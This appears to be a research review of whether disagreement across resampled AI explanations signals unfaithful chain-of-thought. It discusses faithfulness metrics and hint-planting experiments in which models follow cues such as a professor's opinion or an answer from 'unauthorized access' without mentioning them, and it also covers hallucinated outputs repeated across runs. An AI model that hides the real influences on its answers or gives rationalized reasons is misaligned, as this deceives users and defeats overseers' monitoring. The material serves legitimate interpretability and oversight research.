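Disagreement multiplies the odds that an explanation is unfaithful by a ratio: how often reasons vary when explanations are unfaithful, divided by how often they vary when explanations are faithful. If those rates are 40% and 20%, the ratio is 2, and disagreement doubles the odds. Agreement multiplies them by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, which is only mildly reassuring. Stock justifications weaken the signal by making reasons vary less when explanations are unfaithful, and decisions with several sufficient reasons weaken it by making reasons vary more when explanations are faithful. The ratio can fall below 1, in which case disagreement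 is evidence of faithfulness.

The difficulty of the questions can distort this ratio. Suppose reasons vary on 60% of hard questions and 10% of easy ones, whether or not the explanations are faithful. Suppose also that 70% of the unfaithful explanations concern hard questions, compared with 20% of the faithful ones. Then:

P(disagreement | unfaithful) = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45

P(disagreement | faithful) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20

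The ratio is 2.25 overall, but only because the unfaithful explanations are concentrated on hard questions. It is 1 among hard questions alone (0.6/0.6) and 1 among easy ones (0.1/0.1). Disagreement therefore gives the auditor no evidence beyond what the difficulty of the question already provides. If the unfaithful explanations were concentrated on easy questions instead, with the 70% and 20% swapped, the ratio would be 0.44, and disagreement would misleadingly suggest that an explanation was faithful.

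Research gives some reason to expect each kind of distortion. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning was more likely on questions where the model's initial belief was weak. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) finds more "performative" reasoning on easier questions, where the model had in effect settled on an answer early and kept writing. On questions that mainly required recall, probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) could identify the final answer from the start of the reasoning, well before a monitor that read only the text. On harder questions, the probes and the monitor improved together.

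These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of faithfulness. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, call an explanation explanatorily faithful if it reflects how the model made its decision. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning, which it does not when the reasoning is performative. Similarly, the study of confirmation bias found that the answers that stayed the same with and without reasoning were mostly those where the model's belief was strong. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the causal role of reasoning to task difficulty. An auditor should therefore compare explanations for questions of similar difficulty and state which kind of faithfulness is at issue.

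### The assumption that similar decisions have similar reasons

Much of the appeal of resampling comes from the intuition that the same decision should have the same explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, identified three assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness:

- The model assumption: two models make the same predictions exactly when they reason in the same way.
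- The prediction assumption: a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs exactly when its reasoning is similar.
- The linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

Under the prediction assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs. Resampling is the extreme case, because the inputs are identical. By this rule, ten rejections with three different reasons would show that the explanations are unfaithful.

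However, the rule fails when different reasoning leads to the same decision. Zaman and Srivastava produced such cases by editing what models treated as fact. One edited model treated Berlin as the capital of France, and another treated London as the capital. Both should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, which makes them a counterexample to the model assumption. The Athens question, with its two routes to France, is a counterexample to the prediction assumption if the same model sometimes takes one route and sometimes the other.

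Jacovi and Goldberg set out these assumptions without defending them. They noted that the prediction assumption is better suited to disproving faithfulness than to proving it, since a single counterexample can disprove it. They also thought collecting such disproofs was unproductive, because an explanation is simpler than the process it describes and so must be inaccurate somewhere. They asked researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. For a lender, that could mean reporting how often explanations conflict for each type of application, rather than condemning the whole system over one conflict.

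Herrewijnen and colleagues object that nondeterminism makes the model assumption hard to apply to language models. Because outputs vary between runs, even a model compared with itself may not make "the same predictions". Comparing probabilities instead of individual outputs would solve that problem. A model that gives rejection an 80% probability every time is consistent, even if two of its ten verdicts are approvals. But two models with identical probabilities could still reason differently, so comparing probabilities doesn't restore the link between decisions and reasons.

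Herrewijnen and colleagues object to the prediction assumption because tiny changes in a prompt, such as removing a comma, can alter the output. Plain resampling avoids this problem by keeping the prompt fixed. They also advise against treating a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness. That is a good reason to draw several samples, but disagreement between them does not prove unfaithfulness.

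### Self-consistency and the inside of the model

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue more broadly, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, that tests based on outputs measure only self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model might use different internal processes to produce an answer and to explain it, yet keep the two consistent. They compare such tests to a police officer questioning a suspect for hours. A suspect who never changes the story may still be lying, or may slip up later. Resampling is an especially weak test of this kind because the auditor only repeats the same question.

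Faithful explanations need to be consistent only when they explain the same decision. The model that detected the dog on one occasion and missed it on another gave inconsistent explanations, but both could be faithful.

Parcalabescu and Frank proposed CC-SHAP, a measure that compares how a model uses its input when it answers and when it explains. They hide random subsets of the input to estimate how much each input token raises or lowers the probability of the answer. They do the same for every token of the explanation and combine the results. CC-SHAP is one minus the cosine distance between the answer's list of contributions and the explanation's. It ranges from −1 for opposite patterns to 1 for matching ones.

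Suppose debt, credit history and neighbourhood contribute 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to a rejection, and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to its explanation. CC-SHAP is then about 0.28, which suggests that the explanation draws on different facts from the decision. But CC-SHAP does not measure what the explanation says. If the neighbourhood also led the model to give its usual excuse about debt, the contributions to the explanation might be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. CC-SHAP would then be about 0.99, even though the explanation never mentions the neighbourhood.

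CC-SHAP and eight existing tests often gave very different results when researchers compared them on 11 models and five tasks. On one task, between 1% and 65% of the explanations by the base version of Llama 2 7B passed as faithful, depending on the test, so the tests cannot all be measuring the same property well.

They also repeated the tests three times on seven models for one task. Scores from the existing tests varied considerably because the models wrote different explanations in each run. CC-SHAP hardly changed, because the contributions of the input were almost the same across runs even when the explanations differed. This suggests that a model can vary its explanation while using the input similarly, so a change in its stated reason need not reflect a change in its reasoning. It could also mean that CC-SHAP misses important changes in content.

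A test that uses information closer to the model's internal workings is not necessarily better. Zaman and Srivastava used edited models to create pairs of explanations in which the faithful one is known by construction, so a good measure should usually score it higher. They tested seven measures, including CC-SHAP, and all of them often failed to beat random guessing.

Siegel and colleagues replied to Parcalabescu and Frank that if changing an input also changes the model's output probabilities, the model's decision depends on that input, and researchers can check whether the explanation reflects this dependence. They also pointed out that internal tests can fail. Contrast Consistent Search, for example, was supposed to find a model's knowledge from its internal activity, but later research showed that it often picked up unrelated features. They suggested that a reliable assessment may need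 both input-based and internal tests.

Results from Mayne and colleagues support the view that outputs can be informative. Across 18 models, self-explanations reduced another model's prediction errors by 11% to 37%. They also did better than explanations written by different models that had given the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points on average, depending on the model family. If self-explanations were only plausible stories, an explanation from an equally capable model should have worked just as well. The advantage is small, but it suggests that self-explanations contain some information about the model that wrote them.

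This defence applies less well to plain resampling. Siegel et al. and Mayne et al. compare different inputs to learn what a decision depends on. An auditor who submits the same application repeatedly learns how the outputs vary, but not whether the model would have changed its decision for an applicant with less debt.

### What the indistinguishability theorem adds

Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, formalize the objection to output tests as a theorem. They consider any detector that uses only a fixed set of interventions, such as edits to the question or the reasoning, and the model's responses to them. For a model with mechanism M, R(M) is the full list of interventions and responses, and the detector's score is g(R(M)) for some function g.

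They then take two mechanisms. In the faithful mechanism, M₁, the computation described in the reasoning produces the answer. In the other, M₂, the reasoning is epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without helping to produce it. If the two have identical lists of responses, the proof takes one line:

R(M₁) = R(M₂), so g(R(M₁)) = g(R(M₂))

The proof is correct, but its main assumption contains almost the whole conclusion. A detector is a function, so it must give identical scores when it receives identical evidence. The theorem does not show that two mechanisms producing identical evidence exist for a given set of interventions, or how common such pairs might be, and the proof does not construct one.

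It is easy to construct two models that plain resampling cannot tell apart, even though only one gives the real reason for its decision. Suppose an applicant has high debt and lives in a neighbourhood with many minority residents. One model rejects her because of the debt and the other because of the neighbourhood, but both always cite debt. Their samples look the same, so drawing more does not help. If the outputs are random, the models are indistinguishable only when each possible reply has the same probability under both.

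Changing the neighbourhood on the application separates them, because only the second model changes its decision. Whether the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on which interventions the tester uses. Edits to the reasoning can also help when the question is causal faithfulness. By definition, some edit must change the faithful model's answer or its probability, while no edit to epiphenomenal reasoning can do so. The two can respond identically only if the tester has left out every edit that affects the faithful model's answer or its probability. Mohammad and colleagues suggest using richer interventions or data on internal states to distinguish the mechanisms, but warn that using internal data requires its own assumptions.

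The theorem also allows resampling to provide some evidence. For the two models that always cite debt, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, whatever the auditor observes. But other biased models may give a different rationalization in each run, and other faithful models may always cite the same reason. If such models are common enough, disagreement will raise the odds of rationalization on average, even though it can never detect the biased model that always gives the same rationalization.

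## Studies that compare instability with measured faithfulness

To test directly whether unfaithful explanations vary more than faithful ones, a study must score the same explanations separately for faithfulness and for how much they change when the model is run again. Very few studies do both. Most related work replaces one of these scores with another measure, such as how sure the model is of its answer or whether the answer is right.

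### Early answering as a measure of faithfulness

Two studies of repeated sampling measure faithfulness with early answering, a test that Lanham and colleagues designed to detect post hoc reasoning. The tester lets the model write a chain of thought, cuts it short, and asks the model to answer without reasoning further. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after the whole chain, it probably didn't need the rest.

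Suppose a model gives four sentences of reasoning for a loan decision, and the third compares the applicant's debt with the lender's limit. If the model rejects her wherever the reasoning is cut off, even with no reasoning, the decision did not depend on that comparison. If it approves her when the reasoning stops after the first or second sentence, but rejects her once the third is included, the comparison was necessary for the rejection.

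Lanham and colleagues ran the test on a chat model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of reasoning per question, cut each chain short after each sentence in turn, and averaged how often the model's answer differed from the one it gave after the full chain. A higher score means less post hoc reasoning. Scores ranged from 0.02 on easy school science questions to 0.44 on algebra word problems.

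A shorter version of the test compares only the model's answers with no reasoning and with all of it. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one, probably because the larger model could solve more of the questions without written reasoning. The score therefore depends heavily on what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. A capable model can accurately explain how it did an easy sum and still get the lowest possible score. Lanham and colleagues also had no independent record of the model's real reasoning, so they could not check the test's results against it.

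Unstable answers raise the score on the early answering test, and a higher score is interpreted as greater faithfulness. Suppose a model always outputs "reject" when it has to answer immediately, but ten chains of thought lead to six rejections and four approvals. Four of the ten chains changed the answer, so the score is 0.4. If all ten had led to a rejection, the score would have been zero. In general, if the immediate answer is fixed and the most common final answer has a share m of the samples, the score is at least 1 − m.

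This reflects more than the formula. When a model answers the same question repeatedly, only the chain differs, so any variation in the answers must depend on something in the chain, apart from randomness in sampling the final answer. That dependence is evidence of causal faithfulness, although the answer might depend on a stray phrase rather than the stated reasons. A researcher who uses early answering to show that stable explanations are more faithful should therefore hold the answer fixed and compare only the reasons.

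### A correlation across five datasets

Tanneru and colleagues were the first to compare instability directly with measured faithfulness. They took 100 questions from each of five datasets, three of arithmetic word problems and two of common-sense questions with two possible answers. For each question, they used ten paraphrases or five fresh samples. Their evidence only weakly supports their conclusions that stable explanations tend to be more faithful and that their stability score can serve as a test of faithfulness.

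For chains of thought, they measured faithfulness by early answering. They calculated one score per dataset, so their plot has five points, all from InstructGPT. They reported a positive relationship for four of the five. With five points, a rank correlation reaches the usual 5% significance level only if the datasets come in exactly the same order on both scores. If stability and faithfulness were unrelated, at least four of the five datasets would still come in the same order on both scores 14% of the time (17 of the 120 possible orders).

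Differences between the datasets could also produce a rising line. A model that guesses without working will almost never hit the number it would have calculated, but it will match a yes-or-no answer about half the time. The early-answering test therefore tends to give arithmetic higher faithfulness scores, whatever the quality of the explanations. Arithmetic explanations may also be more alike, since a sum leaves less choice of steps than a question about sport. If so, the arithmetic datasets would score higher on both measures even if stability and faithfulness were unrelated within each dataset. An auditor with one applicant's explanation needs to know whether the two are related within a dataset, which five dataset averages can't show.

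The other result concerns explanations that list the most important words in the question. To measure faithfulness, Tanneru and colleagues replaced the listed words with synonyms, asked for a new list and counted how many positions held the expected word. Their stability score also counts matching positions, but after paraphrasing the question or rerunning the model. The two scores come from nearly the same operation, since replacing words with synonyms is a way of paraphrasing the question.

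A simple model shows how this can create a correlation. Suppose a model repeats its original order of three words with probability 1 − q, and otherwise shuffles them at random. A random shuffle leaves one word in three in its old position on average, so the expected score is

(1 − q) + q/3 = 1 − 2q/3

This holds for both scores, with the synonyms in place of the original words. On both, a model that shuffles 30% of the time gets 0.8 and one that shuffles 90% of the time gets 0.4. The scores rise and fall together even if the listed words had no influence on the answer, because neither calculation measures that influence.

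Tanneru and colleagues also reported that correct answers come with more stable explanations than wrong ones. Their appendix gives 20 tests of this for chains of thought, covering two models (InstructGPT and GPT-3.5), five datasets and two sampling methods. Only four tests have a p-value below 0.05, all from InstructGPT on arithmetic, and three of those remain significant after correction for running 20 tests. In six of the 20, the explanations of wrong answers were slightly more stable.

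The link between stability and correctness is probably real for one old model on arithmetic. But it may have little to do with the model's reasons, because arithmetic mistakes tend to differ from sample to sample and the stability score counts a different total as a different step.

### More samples from the same model

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, set out two predictions about sampling a model many times and taking the majority answer. The optimistic prediction is that unfaithful reasoning chains rest on guesses that vary, so the vote filters them out. The pessimistic one is that strong prior beliefs drive unfaithful chains to produce the same answer, which then wins the vote. Resampling could expose rationalizations if the optimistic prediction is right, but it would make them look reliable if the pessimistic one is.

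To find out, Mehta gave four models 100 grade-school arithmetic problems and drew 1, 5 or 20 chains per problem at a temperature of 0.7. The faithfulness score came from the short version of early answering. A second prompt asked for only the final number, at temperature zero, and a chain counted as faithful if its answer differed from that number. These are the shares of chains that counted as faithful:

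| Model | 1 sample | 5 samples | 20 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.540 | 0.510 | 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.270 | 0.891 | 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.440 | 0.476 | 0.541 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 0.260 | 0.212 | 0.217 |

The samples are independent, so a model writing its fifth chain has no access to the other four, and their number cannot affect what it writes. This contradicts Mehta's suggestion that Claude's score jumped because the model overthinks and doubts correct answers when it has to produce several chains.

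The expected score should not depend on the number of samples. If p is the chance that a chain's answer differs from the quick one, the expected share of differing answers is p for one chain, five or twenty. More samples only make the estimate more precise. Chance can't explain the jump between 0.270 and 0.891 either. With one chain on each of 100 problems, the standard error is at most 0.05, so the two scores are more than twelve standard errors apart.

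Something else must have changed between the runs, and other figures in the paper also suggest this. Claude's accuracy with 5 and 20 samples is 74.3%, which is impossible with 100 problems. The largest set of up to 100 problems that could give this figure has 74 problems, with 55 correct. Yet the breakdown by difficulty counts all 100 problems for Claude and implies an accuracy of 74%. The stated total of 26 model calls per problem covers the 1, 5 and 20 chains but leaves none for the quick answers.

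Missing problems alone could not have caused the jump. Even if all 27 chains that changed the answer in the first run came from the 74 remaining problems, the share would rise only to about 36%. Possibly the quick answers were not collected or read correctly. An empty reply differs from every number, so the scoring rule would count it as a sign of faithful reasoning.

Sound data would not have settled the matter either, because the scoring rule determines in advance which of the two predictions holds. A chain counts as unfaithful only if its answer equals the quick answer, which should be the same for every chain on that problem. The unfaithful chains on a problem therefore always agree with each other, whatever the model does, while the faithful ones can differ. A fair test would need a faithfulness score that does not depend on the final answer in this way. It could then compare the scores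 of chains that agree with the majority answer and chains that don't.

The table does show fairly well how often these models need to write out their working. DeepSeek solved about 98% of the problems with a chain of thought, so a quick answer that differed was nearly always wrong. Its score of around one half means it could not solve about half of the problems in a single step.

### Uncertainty about a single answer

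A third approach is to compare unfaithfulness with a model's uncertainty while it writes a single answer. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) did this in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, using five open models, two sets of mathematics problems and one set of questions that require several facts. They reported that one version of their unfaithfulness score rises with uncertainty and another does not.

First, a second language model reads a chain of thought and marks which earlier steps support each later one. Suppose a loan explanation has three steps before the verdict: the applicant's debt is 52% of her income, house prices in her neighbourhood are falling, and the lender's limit is 40%. The verdict follows from the first and third. The researchers then compare the model's probabilities for each word of the verdict when it sees all the steps, only the supporting steps, and no steps.

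They measure the gaps between these probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. D₁ is the gap between all the steps and the supporting ones. It is large if the remark about house prices influenced the verdict even though the argument did not need it. D₂ is the gap between the supporting steps and none. The unfaithfulness score is

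U = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

Liu and colleagues calculate this measure for the final answer alone and for the whole response, summing D₁ and D₂ over every step and the answer. They then correlate both versions with the entropy of the model's probabilities at the answer's words. For the answer alone, the rank correlations range from 0.33 to 0.80 across all models and datasets. For the whole response, there is no clear relationship, and the correlations with the largest model, Qwen3-30B, are only 0.04 to 0.15.

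Much of this difference follows from how the scores are calculated. The answer's D₁ and its entropy both come from the same probabilities at the same words, and both tend to be small when the model is nearly certain. Suppose an irrelevant step multiplies the odds of rejection by 1.5. If the probability of rejection rises from 50% to 60%, D₁ is about 0.020 nats. If the same 1.5-fold increase takes the odds from 666 to 1 to 999 to 1, D₁ is about 0.0001 nats, some 200 times smaller. D₂ had a much weaker relationship with entropy in most cases, so the ratio largely follows D₁.

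The score for the whole response adds up hundreds of words, and the answer is a small part of them, so there is no strong reason to expect the score to follow uncertainty at the answer. When Liu and colleagues compared each step's score with the entropy of that step, the relationship weakened for steps further from the answer and sometimes reversed.

The answer score responds to at least some hidden influences. When Qwen3-30B's prompt included the model's own earlier answer, a claim that an expert had endorsed it and an instruction not to mention this, the average answer score on one mathematics set rose from 3.1% to 5.0%, but the score for the whole response did not rise. The correlation with uncertainty may therefore contain some information about faithfulness, but an unknown share of the correlation comes from the shared arithmetic.

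It also concerns a different kind of uncertainty from the one that resampling measures. The entropy of answers across complete samples has two parts:

H(answer) = H(answer given chain) + I(answer; chain)

The first part is the uncertainty that remains once the model has written a particular chain of thought. The second, called mutual information, is the variation in answers that comes from differences between chains. If every chain ends by stating a verdict, the first part is close to zero, even when half of the chains lead to approval and half to rejection. Liu and colleagues measured the first part. An auditor who reruns the whole response sees both parts together, and the second may be much larger if the model reasons before answering.

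### Unstable explanations and stable mistakes

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) measured both instability and faithfulness, though not from repeated samples. It studied models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. For example, one record might list a Nikon D850 camera with a full-frame sensor and the other a Nikon D750. The model answers yes or no and scores each field or word by how much it mattered. It also proposes a change to the records that would reverse its answer.

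One study tested three models on ten datasets with three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a plain request with ten worked examples. Explanations counted as stable if they stayed similar across the three prompts. To measure faithfulness, the researchers hid the highest-scoring fields and checked how far the model's performance fell. They also checked whether the proposed changes reversed the answer. The self-explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful.

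Instability and unfaithfulness occur in the same systems, which is consistent with instability being a warning sign. This does not show that the unstable explanations were the unfaithful ones, which would require comparing the two scores case by case. As with paraphrased questions, a change in the explanation could also be accurate, especially when one prompt asks for reasoning first.

Teofili and colleagues put the disagreement to practical use in a method called Ellmer, which pools the top features from the explanations under all three prompts and uses them to decide which input changes to test. With two features from each prompt, the pool has between two and six candidates. Established methods, which also change the input and observe the output, gave more trustworthy explanations than the model's own but need many model calls. Ellmer matched their quality with as little as a tenth of the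 computation. The model's explanations were too unreliable to accept on their own, but they helped identify which features to test. If explanations of a loan decision variously cite debt, credit history and time in the job, a lender could test all three by changing them in the application.

Perfect agreement can be just as uninformative. In *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026), three models read a table of statistics on gene activity and selected genes by a stated rule. Each model did every task ten times. In one task, the models chose the top 20 genes from a group of borderline cases, and each model gave the same list all ten times. Riasat compared the lists with the output of standard statistical software using the Jaccard index, the number of genes that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Gemini 3 scored 1.00, Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.14,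 the score for two lists of 20 that share only five genes.

All three models were perfectly stable, so stability could not distinguish the correct model from the two incorrect ones. In another task, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table, and the invented names recurred across runs. A small change of wording could also replace one stable list with another. Gemini, which had matched the software perfectly, produced lists with an overlap of just 0.08 when given two prompts that differed mainly in emphasis.

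Riasat measured whether the answers were correct and did not examine explanations, so the study bears on faithfulness only by analogy. The analogy is close, because whatever makes a model repeat an invented gene name ten times could also make it repeat an invented reason.

### Human labels and the role of wrong answers

Early answering and the other automatic measures rest on assumptions about what faithful reasoning looks like. *FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses human judgment instead. It contains over 1,000 chains of thought from four models, on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful, looking for signs that the model had justified an answer it already had, or that the steps did not lead from the question to the answer. The most common sign was a skipped step.

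The experts labelled the chains separately, discussed the cases on which they disagreed, and discarded those they could not settle. Their final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 depending on the subject, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. But they could read only the text, and a chain that skips a step may still accurately show how the model reached its answer. The labels therefore measure how unfaithful a chain looks to an expert, which is probably related to how unfaithful it is.

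Shen and colleagues tested eleven detectors against the labels, including early answering. They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful chains that are flagged. Across 16 combinations of model and subject, early answering scored between 10.7 and 63.2 out of 100. It beat random guessing in 13 of them, often only slightly. Flagging every chain in the collection would score about 49. A language model that read the chain and judged its faithfulness did better than early answering in 15 of the 16 combinations. Early answering, the measure used in both studies of repeated sampling, therefore agrees poorly with expert readers.

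Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, reanalysed a later release of these labels and found that most automatic scores did little more than detect wrong answers. In that release, 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful led to a wrong answer. Marking every wrong answer as unfaithful gave an AUROC of 0.696, higher than any of the purpose-built metrics. Only a model judge did better, at 0.782.

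They then looked at correct and wrong answers separately. The table gives AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance. Those for the two metrics are based on 633 chains from two open models, and those for the judge are based on all 1,303 chains.

| Detector | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefix instability (high means unfaithful) | 0.626 | 0.659 | 0.481 |
| Step removal (high means unfaithful) | 0.651 | 0.667 | 0.530 |
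| Model judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

On wrong answers, none of the metrics was detectably better than chance, although the samples were too small to rule out a modest effect. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, still had some ability to detect unfaithfulness on these answers. Its instructions described unfaithfulness in much the same terms the experts had used, so part of its success may reflect shared criteria for a bad argument.

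Prefix instability sounds like a measure of disagreement between samples, but it comes from a single chain. After each step, the researchers read off the model's probabilities for the possible answers, and they average how much these change from one step to the next:

PI = [Σₜ ‖pₜ − pₜ₋₁‖₁] / (T − 1), summed over t from 2 to T

Here pₜ is the list of answer probabilities after step t, T is the number of steps, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute changes. Suppose the probability of rejecting an applicant is 60% after the first step, 90% after the second and 95% after the third. The changes for the two possible answers add up to 0.6 between the first two steps and 0.1 between the last two, so the average is 0.35. If the probabilities are instead 60%, 30% and 90%, the changes add up to 0.6 and 1.2, and the average is 0.9.

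Under the logic of early answering, the second chain should be more faithful because its steps make more difference to the answer. But chains with higher prefix instability were more likely to be labeled "unfaithful", both overall and among correct answers. Among wrong answers, there was no relationship. The result may seem to support the idea that instability reveals rationalization, but it concerns changes in a model's answer within one response. The collection has only about one chain from each model for each question, so it can't show whether a model's complete samples disagree.

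The step-removal metric, which deletes one step at a time and records how much the probability of the final answer changes, is reversed in the same way. Its designers took a large change as a sign of faithful reasoning, but on these labels it was a sign of unfaithful reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can recover the answer when a step is missing, while a model that has rationalized a given answer cannot. If they are right, early answering also penalizes this robust reasoning, and a correlation between stability and early answering could mislead even if it were strong.

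Wrong answers dominate the unfaithful chains partly because of how the chains were labelled. The experts probably knew which answers were wrong when they judged the reasoning, and in the earlier release only 52% of the unfaithful chains had wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues base their argument on the contrast between correct and wrong answers, which they think is more robust than the 69% figure.

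The contrast creates a problem for any future test of resampling, since disagreement between sampled answers already predicts mistakes, with an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy. Suppose a disagreement score separates wrong answers from correct ones that well on these chains, and contains no other information about faithfulness. In the later release, 69% of the unfaithful chains and 29% of the faithful ones had wrong answers. Pick one chain of each kind at random. There is a 49% chance that only the unfaithful one has a wrong answer, a 9% chance that only the faithful one does, and a 42% chance that both answers are right or both are wrong. The expected AUROC is then

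0.49 × 0.79 + 0.09 × 0.21 + 0.42 × 0.5 ≈ 0.61

The score would appear to detect unfaithfulness about as well as prefix instability does, even though it would detect only wrong answers. Disagreement would be evidence about explanations only if it separated faithful from unfaithful chains among correct answers alone, or among wrong answers alone.

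## Experiments that plant a hidden influence

Experts who label reasoning as unfaithful can judge only from the text, because nobody knows what produced each answer. A researcher can avoid this problem by adding a possible cause herself. In the loan case, she would submit each application twice, once unchanged and once with the extra line "The branch manager thinks this one is a rejection." If rejections are clearly more common with the extra line, it influenced the decisions, and an explanation that mentions only debt leaves out something that mattered.

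Ordinary resampling cannot show whether a particular influence changed the answer, because every run contains the same influences. Experiments that plant a hint need to count how often the hint changes the answer separately from how often the model gives the hinted answer, since the model might have chosen that answer anyway. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which tests models on medical questions, records both, along with how often the explanation mentions the hint.

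### Two cues that early models almost never mentioned

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions. They used two kinds of cue to influence the models' answers. One was a remark in which the user guessed at an answer but was "curious to hear what you think". For the other, they placed worked examples before the question and reordered the options in those examples so that the correct one was always (A). They focused on questions where the cue pointed to a wrong answer.

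When the models reasoned step by step without worked examples, the user's remark cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 59.6% to 23.3%, a fall of 36.3 percentage points. Claude's accuracy fell from 65.3% to 34.7%. Adding a few ordinary worked examples reduced these drops to 24.1 and 21.5 points, respectively. The always-(A) pattern lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 18.7 points and Claude's by 4.7. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a cued answer, and only one mentioned the cue.

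Almost all of the drop in accuracy came from the models choosing the answer that the cue favoured, so the cue did not merely make them erratic. Turpin and colleagues therefore call the explanations systematically unfaithful, which they distinguish from unfaithfulness due to sampling variation.

The reasoning changed along with the answers. In one question, Claude had to judge whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was plausible. It normally replied that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer. After examples whose answer was always (A), it chose (A), "implausible", and wrote that the phrase was uncommon in soccer and that "eighteen" probably meant a yard line in some other sport. In a sample of 104 unfaithful explanations, 73% supported the cued answer and 15% contained no obvious error.

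Writing out the reasoning sometimes made the models easier to sway. With the user's remark in the prompt and no worked examples, GPT-3.5 got 39.5% of the questions right when it answered immediately and 23.3% when it reasoned first. The reasoning therefore affected the answers, yet it still didn't mention the remark.

### Mention rates in reasoning models

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the same design to models trained to reason at length. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU (academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Some hints looked harmless, such as a professor's opinion, while others were clearly illicit, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a news account of the work, the researchers compared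 each model's answers with and without the hint to see whether the hint had an effect. When the model used the hinted answer, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check whether the chain of thought referred to the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned only 25% of the hints that had influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 39%, according to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young tried the same six categories of hint on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. He ran each of 498 questions at temperature zero, once without a hint and once with each kind. He counted a hint as influential if the model changed its answer to the hinted one, which happened 10,276 times.

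The models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost double its earlier figure. Young gives three likely reasons for the difference: the new hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. A model's size only weakly predicted how often it mentioned the hint.

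The rates also depend on what counts as a mention. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of models.

| Content of the hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase search, then panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
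| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer a grading program expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

If a model notes the professor's view and then argues for the same answer on other grounds, it passes the phrase search but may fail with the judge. For this reason, Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, rejects the idea that a single mention rate is an objective property of a model. The gap between 25% and 69.7% is thus poor evidence that newer models are more candid.

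The result also depends on which text the auditor examines, because reasoning models write a thinking text before the reply that a user normally sees. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), 12 open-weight models acknowledged the hint only in the thinking text in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, and nowhere in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case, where Young's keyword search found the hint in 93% of the thinking texts and in none of the final replies. Young interprets such gaps as systematic suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select one answer, so some replies may have been too short to include any reasons. Either way, an auditor who resamples only the final replies will miss the hint.

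### How a cue changes disagreement

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model chooses the one favoured by a cue with probability p. Two independent samples then disagree with probability

D = 2p(1 − p)

If the model is evenly split without the cue, D is 0.50. If the cue raises p to 95%, D falls to 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.095. The hidden cue produced this high agreement, but an auditor who sees only the cued prompt might well take it for a settled judgment.

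A cue can also have the opposite effect, or none:

| Favoured answer without cue | Favoured answer with cue | Disagreement without cue | Disagreement with cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 95% | 0.50 | 0.095 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.095 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.095 | 0.095 |

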